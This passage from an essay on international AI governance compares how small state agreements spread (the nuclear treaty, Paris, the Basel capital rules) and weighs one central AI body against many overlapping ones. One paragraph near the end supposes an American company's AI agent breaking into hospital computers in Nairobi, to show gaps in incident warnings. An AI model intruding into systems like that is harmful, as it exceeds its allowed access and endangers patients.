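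The plan may well fail, since the group would start with at most a tenth of the world's largest clusters. If it succeeded, the United States and China would face a third frontier developer, one that had never accepted their rules. Cheaper training would have a similar effect but would bring in many more newcomers.

### Do small agreements lead to universal ones?

Agreements among a few states sometimes lead to broader agreements through the UN. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Other governments then won several changes, including an article on disarmament, and the General Assembly endorsed the result in June 1968. A joint announcement on emissions by the United States and China in November 2014 also helped make the Paris climate agreement possible a year later.

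In banking, by contrast, a small group of countries set the rules on capital, and no universal treaty ever replaced them. In 1988 a committee of central bankers from about a dozen rich countries agreed in Basel on how much capital banks should hold against losses. The agreement was not a treaty, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted its standards. Most had no part in writing them. The committee admitted China, India and Brazil only in 2009, after the financial crisis.

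The difference may lie in what the leading states needed from everyone else. To stop the spread of nuclear weapons or cut emissions, they needed other countries to hold back, and those countries could ask for something in return. The Basel members needed much less from other countries, because foreign banks already had a reason to comply if they wanted to do business in New York or London. A few hand-picked cases can't prove this explanation, but it fits the history better than the idea that small agreements naturally grow or replace broader institutions.

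If frontier AI stays expensive, the leading states can set standards among themselves, as the Basel committee does for banking, and let their customers adopt them. If powerful models become cheap to copy or build, the United States and China will need countries like Pakistan and Nigeria to show restraint, and those countries will have a reason to demand access in return.

### One body or many

The arrangement forming around AI is what political scientists call a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single body in charge. Kal Raustiala and David Victor used the term in 2004 to describe the governance of plant genetic resources, over which agricultural, environmental, trade and patent bodies all had some authority. AI now has the UN panel and dialogue, the summit series, the OECD, the Council of Europe's convention, WAICO, the network of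 institutes, the Call and the American-Chinese dialogue, none of which can overrule another.

Robert Keohane and Victor defended such arrangements in 2011, using climate change as their case. They argued that governments disagreed so much about what to do that a single comprehensive treaty would have been weak or impossible, while separate bodies could make progress on different parts of the problem and adapt as they learned. In the case of AI, the institutes can improve their tests while diplomats in New York argue about a fund. A failure in one forum also does less damage. If the trade truce ends and the American-Chinese dialogue ends with it, the UN panel will still publish its report.

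Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed the same choice for AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They argued that one strong body could prevent forum shopping and use money and expertise more efficiently, but warned that it might be slow and brittle, and that its founders would have to trade the depth of its rules against the number of members. A badly designed central body could be worse than none, because it would take the place of a better one that might have developed.

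The burden of having many bodies falls mainly on weaker states. In 2027 a government that wants to follow AI diplomacy will have to send someone to the UN dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May and to the Geneva summit on 21 and 22 June. Britain also wants to make AI central to its G20 presidency, and Japan wants to host its own summit. The United States can staff all of these, but a foreign ministry with two officials for everything digital cannot. Its absence will look like consent to what the other governments decide.

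Overlapping bodies can also leave gaps. Suppose that an American company's AI agent breaks into hospital computers in Nairobi. Any warning sent through the American-Chinese channel would go to Beijing. Kenya belongs to the network of institutes, but that network is for testing. Kenya also signed the Call, in which leaders ask for shared incident reports but don't set up a way to send them. The UN panel could explain the break-in, but only a few months later. Kenya might therefore first learn of it from a journalist, despite being connected to almost all of these arrangements.

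Closing this gap would not require one body for all of AI. Under the 1986 nuclear convention, each member names an office that can receive a warning at any hour, and the IAEA passes warnings on. The UN or another universal body could keep a similar list of offices for AI while smaller groups continued to handle testing and arms limits. This system would still depend on the country where the agent came from to send the first warning.
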